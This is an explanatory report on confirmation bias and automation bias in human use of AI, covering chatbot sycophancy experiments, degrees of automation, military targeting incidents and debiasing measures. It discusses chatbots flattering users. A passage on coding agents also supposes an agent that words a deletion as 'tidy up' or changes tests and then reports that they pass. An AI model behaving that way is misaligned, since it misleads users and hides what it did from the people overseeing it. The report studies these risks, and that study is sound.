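With the uninstructed chatbot, 94% of participants failed to find the rule, yet their confidence rose on average. Participants who saw random examples found the rule five times as often. Most of them also failed, but they discovered that their first guess was wrong. A chatbot can therefore move people away from a mistaken belief if it doesn't select evidence to fit that belief.

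Praise seems to matter less than the choice of examples. In a fifth version, the researchers told the chatbot to validate participants' thinking enthusiastically but gave it no instructions on choosing triplets, and 11.8% of participants found the rule.

The experiment compared different chatbots but had no group that worked without one. People in Wason's original task misled themselves in a similar way, so participants may have done just as badly without the uninstructed chatbot. The experiment also doesn't show that people ask narrower questions as their confidence grows, because the procedure required everyone to state a guess in every round. That last step in the cycle is plausible but has less evidence than the others.

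Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions*, report preliminary results suggesting that AI may leave an existing bias largely unchanged. Participants continued to favour information that fitted their overall belief. Neither interacting with an AI nor receiving guidance on how to prompt it made a significant difference, even though the AI was better than the human groups at identifying credible information.

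### Chatbots that agree with their users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them, even when criticism would be more useful. Training may encourage it, because developers use people's ratings to improve their models and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured the tendency in GPT-5.4-mini by repeatedly challenging its answers to factual questions. Its accuracy under this pressure was 59.6% without special instructions, 81.9% when they told it to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7% when they told it to put agreement first.

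Sycophantic answers can affect personal judgements. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read an AI's response to an invented conflict between people, and in the other they discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. According to Batista and Griffiths's summary, it left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The experiments compared it with an AI that did not take the user's side, so they don't show whether people would have been better off without any AI.

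The evidence on political opinions is more mixed. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. There was no significant difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions. People who used the accuracy-first version were more likely to become less confident than those who used the ordinary one, but they also found it less respectful and less satisfying. Only about 50 people used each version, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on opinions. Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied four polarised political issues and, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, found that explicitly sycophantic models sometimes shifted attitudes but standard models did not.

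Li, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Improving Quality or Catering to Users?*, found that answers matching what people expected raised their trust when the quality of the information was low but reduced it when the quality was high.

### Slanted advice that brings people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment provides the clearest evidence against a general spiral of confirmation. In it, 1,510 people in the United States each made ten of 30 possible decisions, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill and judging an economic policy. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then decided without AI, after talking to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

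The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side in 62% of the considerations it raised, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without AI, the two groups' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and talking to the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22. The more sycophantic chatbot raised supporting considerations 77% of the time and had no significant effect on the gap. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push the groups further apart.

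Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some sycophancy and allow for it. Suppose one user plans to give away 70% of a sum and another 30%, and the chatbot's unslanted advice to both would be 50%. If it shifts its advice 10 points in the direction each user leans, they hear 60% and 40%. Users who expect this and correct for it both arrive at 50%. If the slant grows to 30 points, they hear 80% and 20%, still correct for only 10 points, and end up back at 70% and 30%. This would explain why the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap and the more sycophantic one did not. The gap also narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly, who had more chance to learn about its slant.

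A smaller gap is not always an improvement, since two people with different values may have good reason to give different amounts. On tasks that had a correct answer, though, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision. The two groups did not move further apart in how sure they were that the right choice was on their side, so this was not simply greater confidence in their original leaning.

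The number puzzle gave the opposite result, probably because the chatbot provided less information. Its examples were chosen to fit the participant's guess and contained almost nothing else of use, whereas a conversation about a tax bill can include a correct calculation whichever side the user favours. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the gap narrowed more when the chatbot stated more facts and raised more opposing considerations. A slanted answer can therefore help if it contains something the user did not know. But a long list of reasons supporting the user's view is weak evidence that the view is right, because the chatbot would have supported the opposite view if the user had leaned that way.

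Market pressure may not make chatbots much more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This result and the low ratings for Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version suggest that many users prefer roughly the amount of agreement they already get.

These chatbot experiments used puzzles, economic choices, personal conflicts or opinions, not professional decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had chosen a leaning only minutes earlier and had little reason to defend it. A physician who has already told a patient he has bronchitis has more at stake, but she also knows enough to notice when a chatbot's answer leaves out pneumonia. The property experts are the closest comparison among professionals, and the most confident of them gave the least weight to explanations that contradicted their views.

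## From advisory tools to autonomous systems

If a chatbot leaves out pneumonia, the omission does no harm until a physician acts on the answer. By contrast, an autonomous system, once activated, selects and carries out actions without further human input. Wording can still matter, because people decide whether to use the system, what it may do and when to stop it, and they base those decisions on test results, status displays and reports that can be worded in different ways.

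### Degrees of automation

Many systems fall somewhere between advising and acting alone. A common scheme, by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when a machine takes on later stages or does more within one of them. In the hospital, the degrees could look like this:

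| What the system does | Example | If the physician does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Shows information | Enlarges a cloudy area on the X-ray | No treatment |
| Analyses it | "30% probability of pneumonia" | No treatment |
| Recommends an action | "Start antibiotics" | No treatment |
| Acts after approval | Sends a prescription once she confirms it | No treatment |
| Acts unless stopped | Sends it after ten minutes unless she cancels | Treatment |
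| Acts alone | Sends it and records that it did so | Treatment |

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three degrees of automation in a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. One aid diagnosed faults, a second also recommended repairs, and a third carried out the repairs once the participant agreed. All three improved performance and reduced workload, by amounts that depended on the degree of automation. When participants later had to work without help, only those who had used the most automated aid had trouble. But automation bias appeared with all three aids.

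A second experiment examined how people come to follow a system's wrong diagnosis. Some participants checked only part of the evidence, some saw contradictory readings and discounted them, and others looked at the readings without taking them in. Discounting contradictory evidence resembles confirmation bias, except that the belief came from the system. An operator can therefore adopt the system's answer through automation bias and then defend it as if it were her own.

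*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) combined 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the automation functioned, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when it failed. These drawbacks appeared mainly when systems went from analysing information to selecting an action. This is roughly the boundary between descriptive and prescriptive outputs, where results also differed in the crisis-call experiment.

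Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. In an invented example, operators with low automation handle 90% of cases correctly when it works and 70% when it fails, while operators with high automation handle 98% and 30%. High automation then produces fewer errors overall unless it fails in more than about one case in six. If an error during a failure does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, high automation does less harm overall only if it fails in fewer than about one case in 50.

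A system can also gain influence without any change in its design. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft and colleagues (2023) studied a simulated air traffic control task and used a computational model to infer how people combined an aid's answers with what they saw on the screen. People mostly treated the aid as an adviser when it was right 75% of the time, but its answers fed directly into their decisions when it was right 95% of the time. Relying more on the better aid is reasonable, but a tool can therefore become more autonomous in practice as it improves.

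Keeping a person involved does not guarantee better results. In the experiments in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, people working with an aid mostly did worse than the automation would have done alone. This is an argument for automating tasks with a clear right answer, but a weaker one for automating decisions that also require a value judgement, such as whether an attack would cause too much harm to civilians.

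No experiment appears to have varied framing or prior belief together with the degree of automation. Such an experiment could directly test whether framing effects and confirmation bias grow or shrink as systems take over decisions. In the West Point and driving-simulator studies, the description of the adviser varied, but participants always made the final choice. The comparison between advisory and autonomous systems therefore rests on inference from advisory experiments, general research on automation and a few well-documented incidents.

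### Before, during and after the action

Framing and confirmation bias can affect every case an operator handles with an advisory tool, but with an autonomous system they can affect choices people make before switching it on. Suppose the hospital lets its system prescribe antibiotics by itself, and a committee chooses how probable pneumonia must be before it does so. The committee might accept a threshold of 0.35 after reading that this threshold "catches 92% of pneumonias", but lower it to 0.25 after reading that the same threshold "misses 8%". The patient with a 30% probability, like every other patient between the two thresholds, would get antibiotics only under the second wording.

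If 1,000 patients a year fall in that range, and the wording changes one decision in ten, whoever makes it, then with an advisory tool it changes about 100 treatments a year. With the autonomous system, it has a one-in-ten chance of changing all 1,000. The expected number is the same, but physicians' errors are scattered, while the committee's error affects every patient in the range. However, the committee has time to ask for both wordings, and it has to get only one decision right.

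Confirmation bias can also enter through the choice of tests. A team that is confident in its system may test it mainly on clear images from its own hospital, much as Wason's participants proposed only triplets that fitted their guess. Success on those images would not show whether the system also works on unclear images or at other hospitals. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that users of an autonomous weapon make their legal assessments before activating it. They can limit the types of target, the area and the duration, but an initially correct assessment may become obsolete if the situation changes or the operation lasts a long time.

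Moving human judgment to an earlier stage also removes some opportunities for bias. If officials no longer handle individual cases, they can't follow the system's advice in some cases and ignore it in others, so selective adherence ends there. But a stereotype that shaped the system's criteria would affect everyone who matched them.

A supervisor decides whether to intervene while an autonomous system runs. Suppose that in the time available she judges 50% of the proposed actions to be right and 20% wrong, but can't decide about the other 30%. The system carries out 50% of the actions if it needs her approval, and 80% if it acts unless she objects. Replacing "confirm to proceed" with "cancel to stop" therefore changes what happens when she is unsure, as well as how the choice is worded. Her opinion of the system matters most in these uncertain cases, where an odd action may look like a clever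 solution if she trusts the system and like a fault if she distrusts it.

After an autonomous system acts, its user has to judge how well it did, often from the system's own report. A report of "task completed" may leave out two failed attempts, and the user has no earlier estimate to compare it with. Blanchard and Bruun note that decision-support systems can also help assess the damage after an attack, so someone who uses an autonomous weapon may rely on an advisory tool to learn what the weapon did. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, whether a human or a machine made the decision.

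### Approval in name only

In their comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun distinguish two routes to unintended harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, so the risk is direct. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, the risk is indirect, because harm follows only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. That person has a chance to catch the error, but only if they can recognise it and have time to respond.

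The same equipment can be an advisory tool or an autonomous weapon. The Patriot, a US air defence system, has a manual mode in which the operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, it fires at the target without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that whether a system is advisory or autonomous can depend on how a military configures and commands it, as well as on its technology. They also warn that an advisory tool can become an autonomous weapon in practice when speed and automation bias lead the operator to passively approve whatever it recommends.

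Signal detection theory provides one way to tell whether approval is merely nominal. Its sensitivity measure, d′, shows how well an operator distinguishes correct recommendations from wrong ones. An operator who approves 98% of the correct recommendations and 97% of the wrong ones has a d′ of only 0.17, so her review adds almost nothing to the system's recommendations. The overall approval rate can't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 98% of the recommendations if 98% of them were correct.

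The best-known dispute over nominal approval concerns Israel's operations in Gaza. Blanchard and Bruun summarise reports that a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") recommends targets from combined intelligence data and that a human formally authorises each strike. They argue that a system built to recommend targets rapidly could amount to automated targeting unless it has well-designed controls. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a particular place.

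The most serious allegations concern a third system, Lavender. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine quoted intelligence officers who said Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinian men as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10% of cases. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described its systems as tools that help analysts and said analysts must examine each target independently.

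If the officers' account is accurate, the check could catch very few errors. Of 1,000 people marked, 100 would be wrongly marked, and if five of those were women, the check would catch them but miss the 95 men. The reviewer would expect to hear a man's voice whether or not the man is a militant, so hearing one is almost no evidence that the identification is right. But a short check would not by itself show confirmation bias, since the reviewers may have been ordered to work quickly. The two accounts also partly concern different things, because a military can require independent examination while some units neglect it. Records of how often analysts rejected correct and incorrect identifications would help settle the matter, but none are public.

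### Approving a software agent's actions

Programmers face a milder version of the same problem when they use coding agents, which edit files and run commands. Many agents ask for permission before each action that could do damage. In a March 2026 engineering article, *Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic said that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests.

As with targeting recommendations, the approval rate does not show how carefully people check, since someone who rejected 7% of the requests at random would have the same rate. Anthropic calls the danger approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many requests. Testing for it would require adding harmless but clearly wrong requests and counting how many of them users reject.

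Other data suggest that experienced users change how they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% with experience. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

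Interruptions may have increased partly because users who have switched off approval requests can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it, so they have to interrupt the agent. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who dislike the agent may stop using it before they gain much experience. The figures show that supervision changes, but not whether it catches more mistakes.

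A software agent also has more control over framing than a weapon does, because it can write its own request. "Tidy up the project folder" and "permanently delete 214 files" could describe the same action, but the first leaves out what the user most needs to know. She may then assume the missing details match what she expects. If she asked the agent to fix a bug and it reports that all tests now pass, she may take this as confirmation that the bug is gone, although the agent could have changed the tests. When an agent words each request separately, this problem can vary from one action to the next, so a user can't learn to correct for it as she could with a fixed form.

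### What an inquiry can establish

Inquiries into military accidents examine how operators acted in real danger, which experiments rarely do, and they often have recordings and witnesses that researchers lack. By comparing a system's recordings with what people said at the time, investigators can establish that an operator misreported a display. It is harder to establish why, because stress, poor design and confirmation bias can all produce the same mistaken report.

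Investigators also know how the event ended, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. They usually examine only disasters. If crews interpreted ambiguous data in line with their expectations in 30% of both successful and failed operations, investigators of the failures would keep finding this bias without showing that it made failure more likely. They can support a causal explanation by showing that each step was possible and that alternatives fit the evidence less well, but they can't rerun the event with a different display.

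#### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system tracked the airliner by radar after it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's recordings with the crew's reports:

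| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Flight path | Climbing steadily | Descending towards the ship |
| Transponder signal | Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | Mode II, a military signal that the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The system's data were therefore more accurate than the crew's account of them. In his report, Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone. Fogarty suggested that crew members had become convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 and had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, a process he called "scenario fulfillment". This is close to Nickerson's definition of confirmation bias. Fogarty also mentioned stress and fixation on the task, and O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

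Intelligence had warned of F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and the ship may have received a military signal. The investigators thought that an operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Once the crew had this signal, it was reasonable to suspect a fighter. Their error was to keep reporting a descent while the altitude readings rose.

The display made that error easier because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. A crew member had to read successive numbers on a small display and work out whether they were rising or falling. This was a problem of presentation, but it was not shown to be a framing effect, because nobody tested whether the same crew would have decided differently with a different display.

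According to some later accounts, the system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number could have received data on that other aircraft, which might explain the reported descent. If this happened, part of what looks like confirmation bias was the result of a labelling error.

Whether an autonomous Aegis would have spared the airliner depends on the rules people would have given it. It would have held fire if programmed to treat any climbing aircraft with a civilian signal as harmless, but it might have fired if programmed to engage any aircraft that approached the ship and ignored radio warnings.

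#### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. People had made some of the decisive mistakes before either aircraft appeared on a screen. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

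A British inquiry found several contributing causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider view of the airspace. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered weapons from around the world instead of focusing on those Iraq might have. The operators had learned to recognise general types of threat, but had little training in spotting false alarms.

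The operators formally made the decision, but they had little information they could use to challenge the classification. Auto-fire mode would probably have produced the same result. Following the system may also have seemed safer, since a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre in *Army of None*, a false track had appeared to show an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without realising that the system was in auto-fire mode and would then fire by itself. The officer misunderstood what the system was allowed to do rather than what it had detected.

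The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published the summary of its own review in 2005. It found that Patriot batteries ran largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 allied aircraft sorties.

These numbers create a base-rate problem. If a system mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would report about four false missiles over the 41,000 sorties. With nine real missiles, almost a third of its missile identifications would be wrong, even though it classified 99.99% of the aircraft correctly. An officer who saw only the 99.99% figure before choosing a firing mode could badly underestimate the danger. The inquiries showed how decisions about training, target types and firing modes can leave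 an operator with little to decide. They did not show that anyone made this base-rate error, and neither loss is clear evidence of confirmation bias.

#### Kabul, 2021

The official review of a US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 mentions confirmation bias by name. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Crootof (2026) notes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the United States called the strike a "tragic mistake". There is no public evidence that an AI system recommended the target.

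On 29 August 2021, the US military launched a drone strike on a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul after following it for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces had intelligence about a possible further attack involving such a car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. The drone operators interpreted his stops and the containers he loaded, which probably held water, as preparations for a bombing. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, attributed the strike to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He also found that the team had missed a child who was visible in the video near the car about two minutes before the launch.

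Nickerson's likelihood ratio shows why hours of observation could add so little evidence of an attack. Many innocent drivers in Kabul owned white Corollas, visited several addresses and carried containers. If each observation had a ratio of 1.5, like the hospital's pneumonia flag, five independent observations would multiply the odds of an attack by about 7.6, raising a probability of 0.1% to about 0.8%. The team started with a higher probability because it had followed the car from a suspected militant location, but the later observations still deserved little weight.

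The review had no control group, and Said knew the driver was innocent when he examined the video. His diagnosis is still more persuasive than simply blaming human error, because the team interpreted a series of ambiguous events as support for the same conclusion. The case also shows that people can make this kind of mistake without an AI recommendation. An AI system could have offered a competing explanation or added a confident label to the mistaken one.

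#### Minab, 2026

The public still has no official findings on the US missile strike that hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

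US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence and supports decisions. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said it helped identify priority targets and choose weapons. O'Connor says it contributed to strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, though many people shared the work and the military had prepared some targets long before.

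In March, the White House confirmed an investigation and promised that the Pentagon would release a full report, as Amnesty International USA recounts. The head of US Central Command said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. Everything known about the causes therefore comes from journalists and their mostly unnamed sources:

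- **Outdated data.** Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 11 March that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible. The strike was reportedly based on old targeting data. The school had once been part of a neighbouring military base, according to Gizmodo.
- **A missed note.** The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The note did not reach the people who needed it, partly because the military's systems were not connected.
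- **Ignored warnings.** Three sources told CNN that personnel had ignored repeated warnings to check the old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's summary adds that the platform used to develop targets had displayed such alerts.
- **Reliance on AI.** Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators listed reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the contributing causes. This claim appears to come from a Bloomberg investigation, which Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, says cited officials involved in an unreleased review.

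In an earlier account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) instead blames human error, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the base was probably on a target list that US personnel had compiled over decades, and that human analysts had missed the school. Human reviewers would normally check such a target again in the last day or two before a strike. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the error, since satellite images showed a new wall and a separate entrance, and even an internet search could have revealed the school.

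These accounts are compatible if some people created the outdated entry and others later relied on the software instead of checking it. "Human error" and "overreliance on AI" would then describe different steps in the same failure. Crootof holds the Pentagon responsible, as her title indicates, and recalls earlier strikes that killed civilians and in which AI had no prominent role.

The companies have said little about the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly included Anthropic's model Claude, but a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in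 the strike. Both companies have a stake in whether their software is blamed, and these statements do not rule out that people trusted the platform too much.

The press accounts also do not establish confirmation bias. Reviewers who believed the site was a military base may have read ambiguous images as support for that belief. But they may never have compared old and new images, or may have skipped the alerts because they had no time. If the alerts appeared, their wording might have mattered too, because "Intelligence last verified in 2016" and "possible civilian site" would prompt different questions. No public source gives the text of the alerts.

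Even a complete inquiry might not establish what the AI contributed. A US military spokesperson told Airwars that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes (*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). That statement came from an investigation of a different strike, so Maven's records from Iran may be better.

Comparing many strikes avoids some of the limits of a single inquiry, but can make it harder to isolate the effect of AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early US military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which increased around the time the AI was introduced. However, the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, the year the Pentagon launched Project Maven, so the increase does not show that AI caused the additional harm.

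For Minab, investigators would need to know whether Maven recommended or ranked the site, what it displayed, whether anyone opened the alerts, and how long each reviewer spent on the target. They would also need any assessments the reviewers recorded before seeing Maven's output.

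## Measures meant to reduce the two effects

Reviewers can record their own assessment of a target before they open the system's output, so that investigators can later see what the output changed. Hospitals and employers can use the same step to try to improve decisions. Other measures include giving operators more time, requiring them to explain their choices, telling them about the system's errors and having someone else check the case. Most of the experiments test whether people rely too much on the system, and few test whether they cling to their own first opinion.

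### Judging before or after the advice

A physician who reads the X-ray before seeing the system's answer forms an independent judgement, but she then has an opinion to defend. If she sees the answer first, she may anchor on it.

In *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, Joaquin (2023) describes an experiment by Koehler and Beauregard that shows one danger of seeing advice first. People estimated the year of a historical event. Those who had first seen an adviser's estimate gave answers closer to it and were more confident that the adviser was accurate. The advice had helped shape the answers that seemed to support it, which Koehler and Beauregard called an "illusion of confirmation".

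In Joaquin's own experiment, a master's thesis at the University of Georgia, participants making investment decisions without help reacted too little to new information. Accurate advice from an algorithm improved their decisions if they saw it at the start. If they saw it after making an estimate, they stayed close to that estimate and were not significantly more accurate than people without advice.

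The better order therefore depends on the quality of the advice. Suppose a pathologist working alone would estimate that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, when the truth is 50%. She moves 0.3 of the way towards the system's advice if she makes her own estimate first, and 0.6 of the way if she sees the advice first. If the advice is 50%, seeing it first brings her closer to the truth, at 42% instead of 36%. If the advice is 10%, seeing it first leaves her further from the truth, at 18% instead of 24%.

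An experiment by Rader and colleagues, which Joaquin also summarises, fits this pattern. People guessed the ages of strangers in photographs, and advice made them more accurate whether they saw it before or after making their own guess. But when the advice was extreme, those who saw it first did worse than those who had already guessed.

Tejeda and colleagues found no evidence that accuracy depended on whether people saw the AI's advice alongside the case or after giving a first answer. Participants identified objects in distorted photographs with help from one of three AI systems. Their average accuracy with the three systems was 57%, 62% and 68% when the advice appeared beside the photograph, and 56%, 61% and 65% when it came after a first answer. However, only 20 to 25 people used each system in each order. Participants also learned the right answer after every photograph, which helped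 them discover when to trust the AI, whereas a physician may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

Making a judgement before seeing the AI's output takes longer, because the operator has to do the whole task herself, but it may also preserve her skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which, within three months of AI's introduction, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. Regular unaided judgements might prevent some of that loss, but the study did not test this.

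### Placing a summary before or after its sources

Shopping sites and search engines often put an AI summary above the material it summarises. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested this placement with 278 people in the United States, who imagined buying four products for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or a set of four reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers randomly assigned which came first. They also edited real Amazon summaries into favourable and unfavourable versions, so the summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

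The published model implies these average shifts towards the summary, on a five-point scale of attitude to the product:

| | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Favourable summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The summary had much more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchored people's judgement and that only the reviews could overcome that anchoring.

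Anchoring is not the only possible explanation. Someone who has just read the reviews learns little from a summary and has some reason to doubt one that contradicts them. That reason is limited, because a fair summary of many reviews can differ from four of them. Favourable summaries may also have had less effect because the seller's description had already raised people's ratings.

Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, although it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. Wang and colleagues infer that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. However, they asked participants about helpfulness, and someone can find a summary unhelpful and still know that it swayed her.

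A hospital could apply the finding by showing test results above the AI's summary of them. This would make the summary somewhat less convenient, and an experiment with shoppers cannot show whether clinicians would decide better.

### More time to decide

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether more time helps people reject an AI's wrong answers. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, with the AI's prediction on the screen. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions. Participants disagreed with these 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

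The estimate is imprecise, since the published interval is compatible with an increase of about 2 to 27 percentage points over the extra 15 seconds. But people disagreed with the other predictions only about 10% of the time, however long they had, so the extra time did not simply make them reject the AI more often.

A second experiment with 479 people gave participants 25 seconds for cases where the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds for cases where it was high. One group also saw whether the confidence was low or high, to explain the time limit.

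| Group | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Adjusting the time had little effect unless participants also saw the reason for it. Even then, they regained only about a quarter of the accuracy they had lost to the AI's wrong answers, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. No group saw the confidence labels without the adjusted time, so the labels alone may have produced the gain.

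Rosbach and colleagues similarly found that the AI's estimate influenced pathologists more when they were under time pressure. Neither result shows that more time reduces confirmation bias. Rastogi and colleagues did not record participants' opinions before showing them the AI's prediction, and a physician who already has an opinion could spend the extra seconds looking for signs that support it.

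### Questions and counterevidence

Asking people to consider the opposite is a more direct remedy for confirmation bias. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies on both sides of the issue. They asked some participants to consider whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This reduced participants' tendency to favour studies that supported their own views, while an instruction to be fair and unbiased did not.

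Counterevidence may work less well when a machine selects it. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, more people found the rule when they saw random examples than when they saw examples chosen to contradict their guesses. A physician may likewise learn more from the full list of test results than from a paragraph of arguments against her diagnosis.

Wang and colleagues cite a study of diabetes prediction in which combining explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance on the AI and improved accuracy.

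*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, Delft University of Technology, 2026) discusses two such tools. The paper is mainly about operators who follow a system even after seeing evidence that it is wrong. A *reflection machine* asks questions about a recommendation, such as which alternatives exist and what the system may have overlooked. A *defeater* points out a possible flaw, either by questioning the basis of the output or by presenting evidence for another answer. If a system diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray, for example, a defeater might warn that the image is blurred or that blood results fit bronchitis better.

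The paper makes a philosophical case for the tools and reports no experiment with either, although it cites research suggesting that prompts to reflect may help against automation bias. It acknowledges that reflection takes time and so does not suit decisions that people must make within seconds. It also acknowledges that operators may answer the questions as a formality and that too many defeaters could overload them.

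Jovchevski and colleagues argue that operators are less likely to defer to a reflection machine because it presents questions instead of statements of fact. But a question can suggest an answer. If the screen displays "Have you considered bronchitis?", the physician may reasonably suppose that the software has found some sign of it.

A defeater is useful only if it appears with a larger share of wrong outputs than of right ones. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a defeater appears with 12 of the 20 wrong outputs and 16 of the 80 right ones. An output with a defeater is then wrong 43% of the time, and one without it 11% of the time, so the physician knows which outputs to check more carefully. If the defeater appeared with every output, it would not help her tell right outputs from wrong ones.

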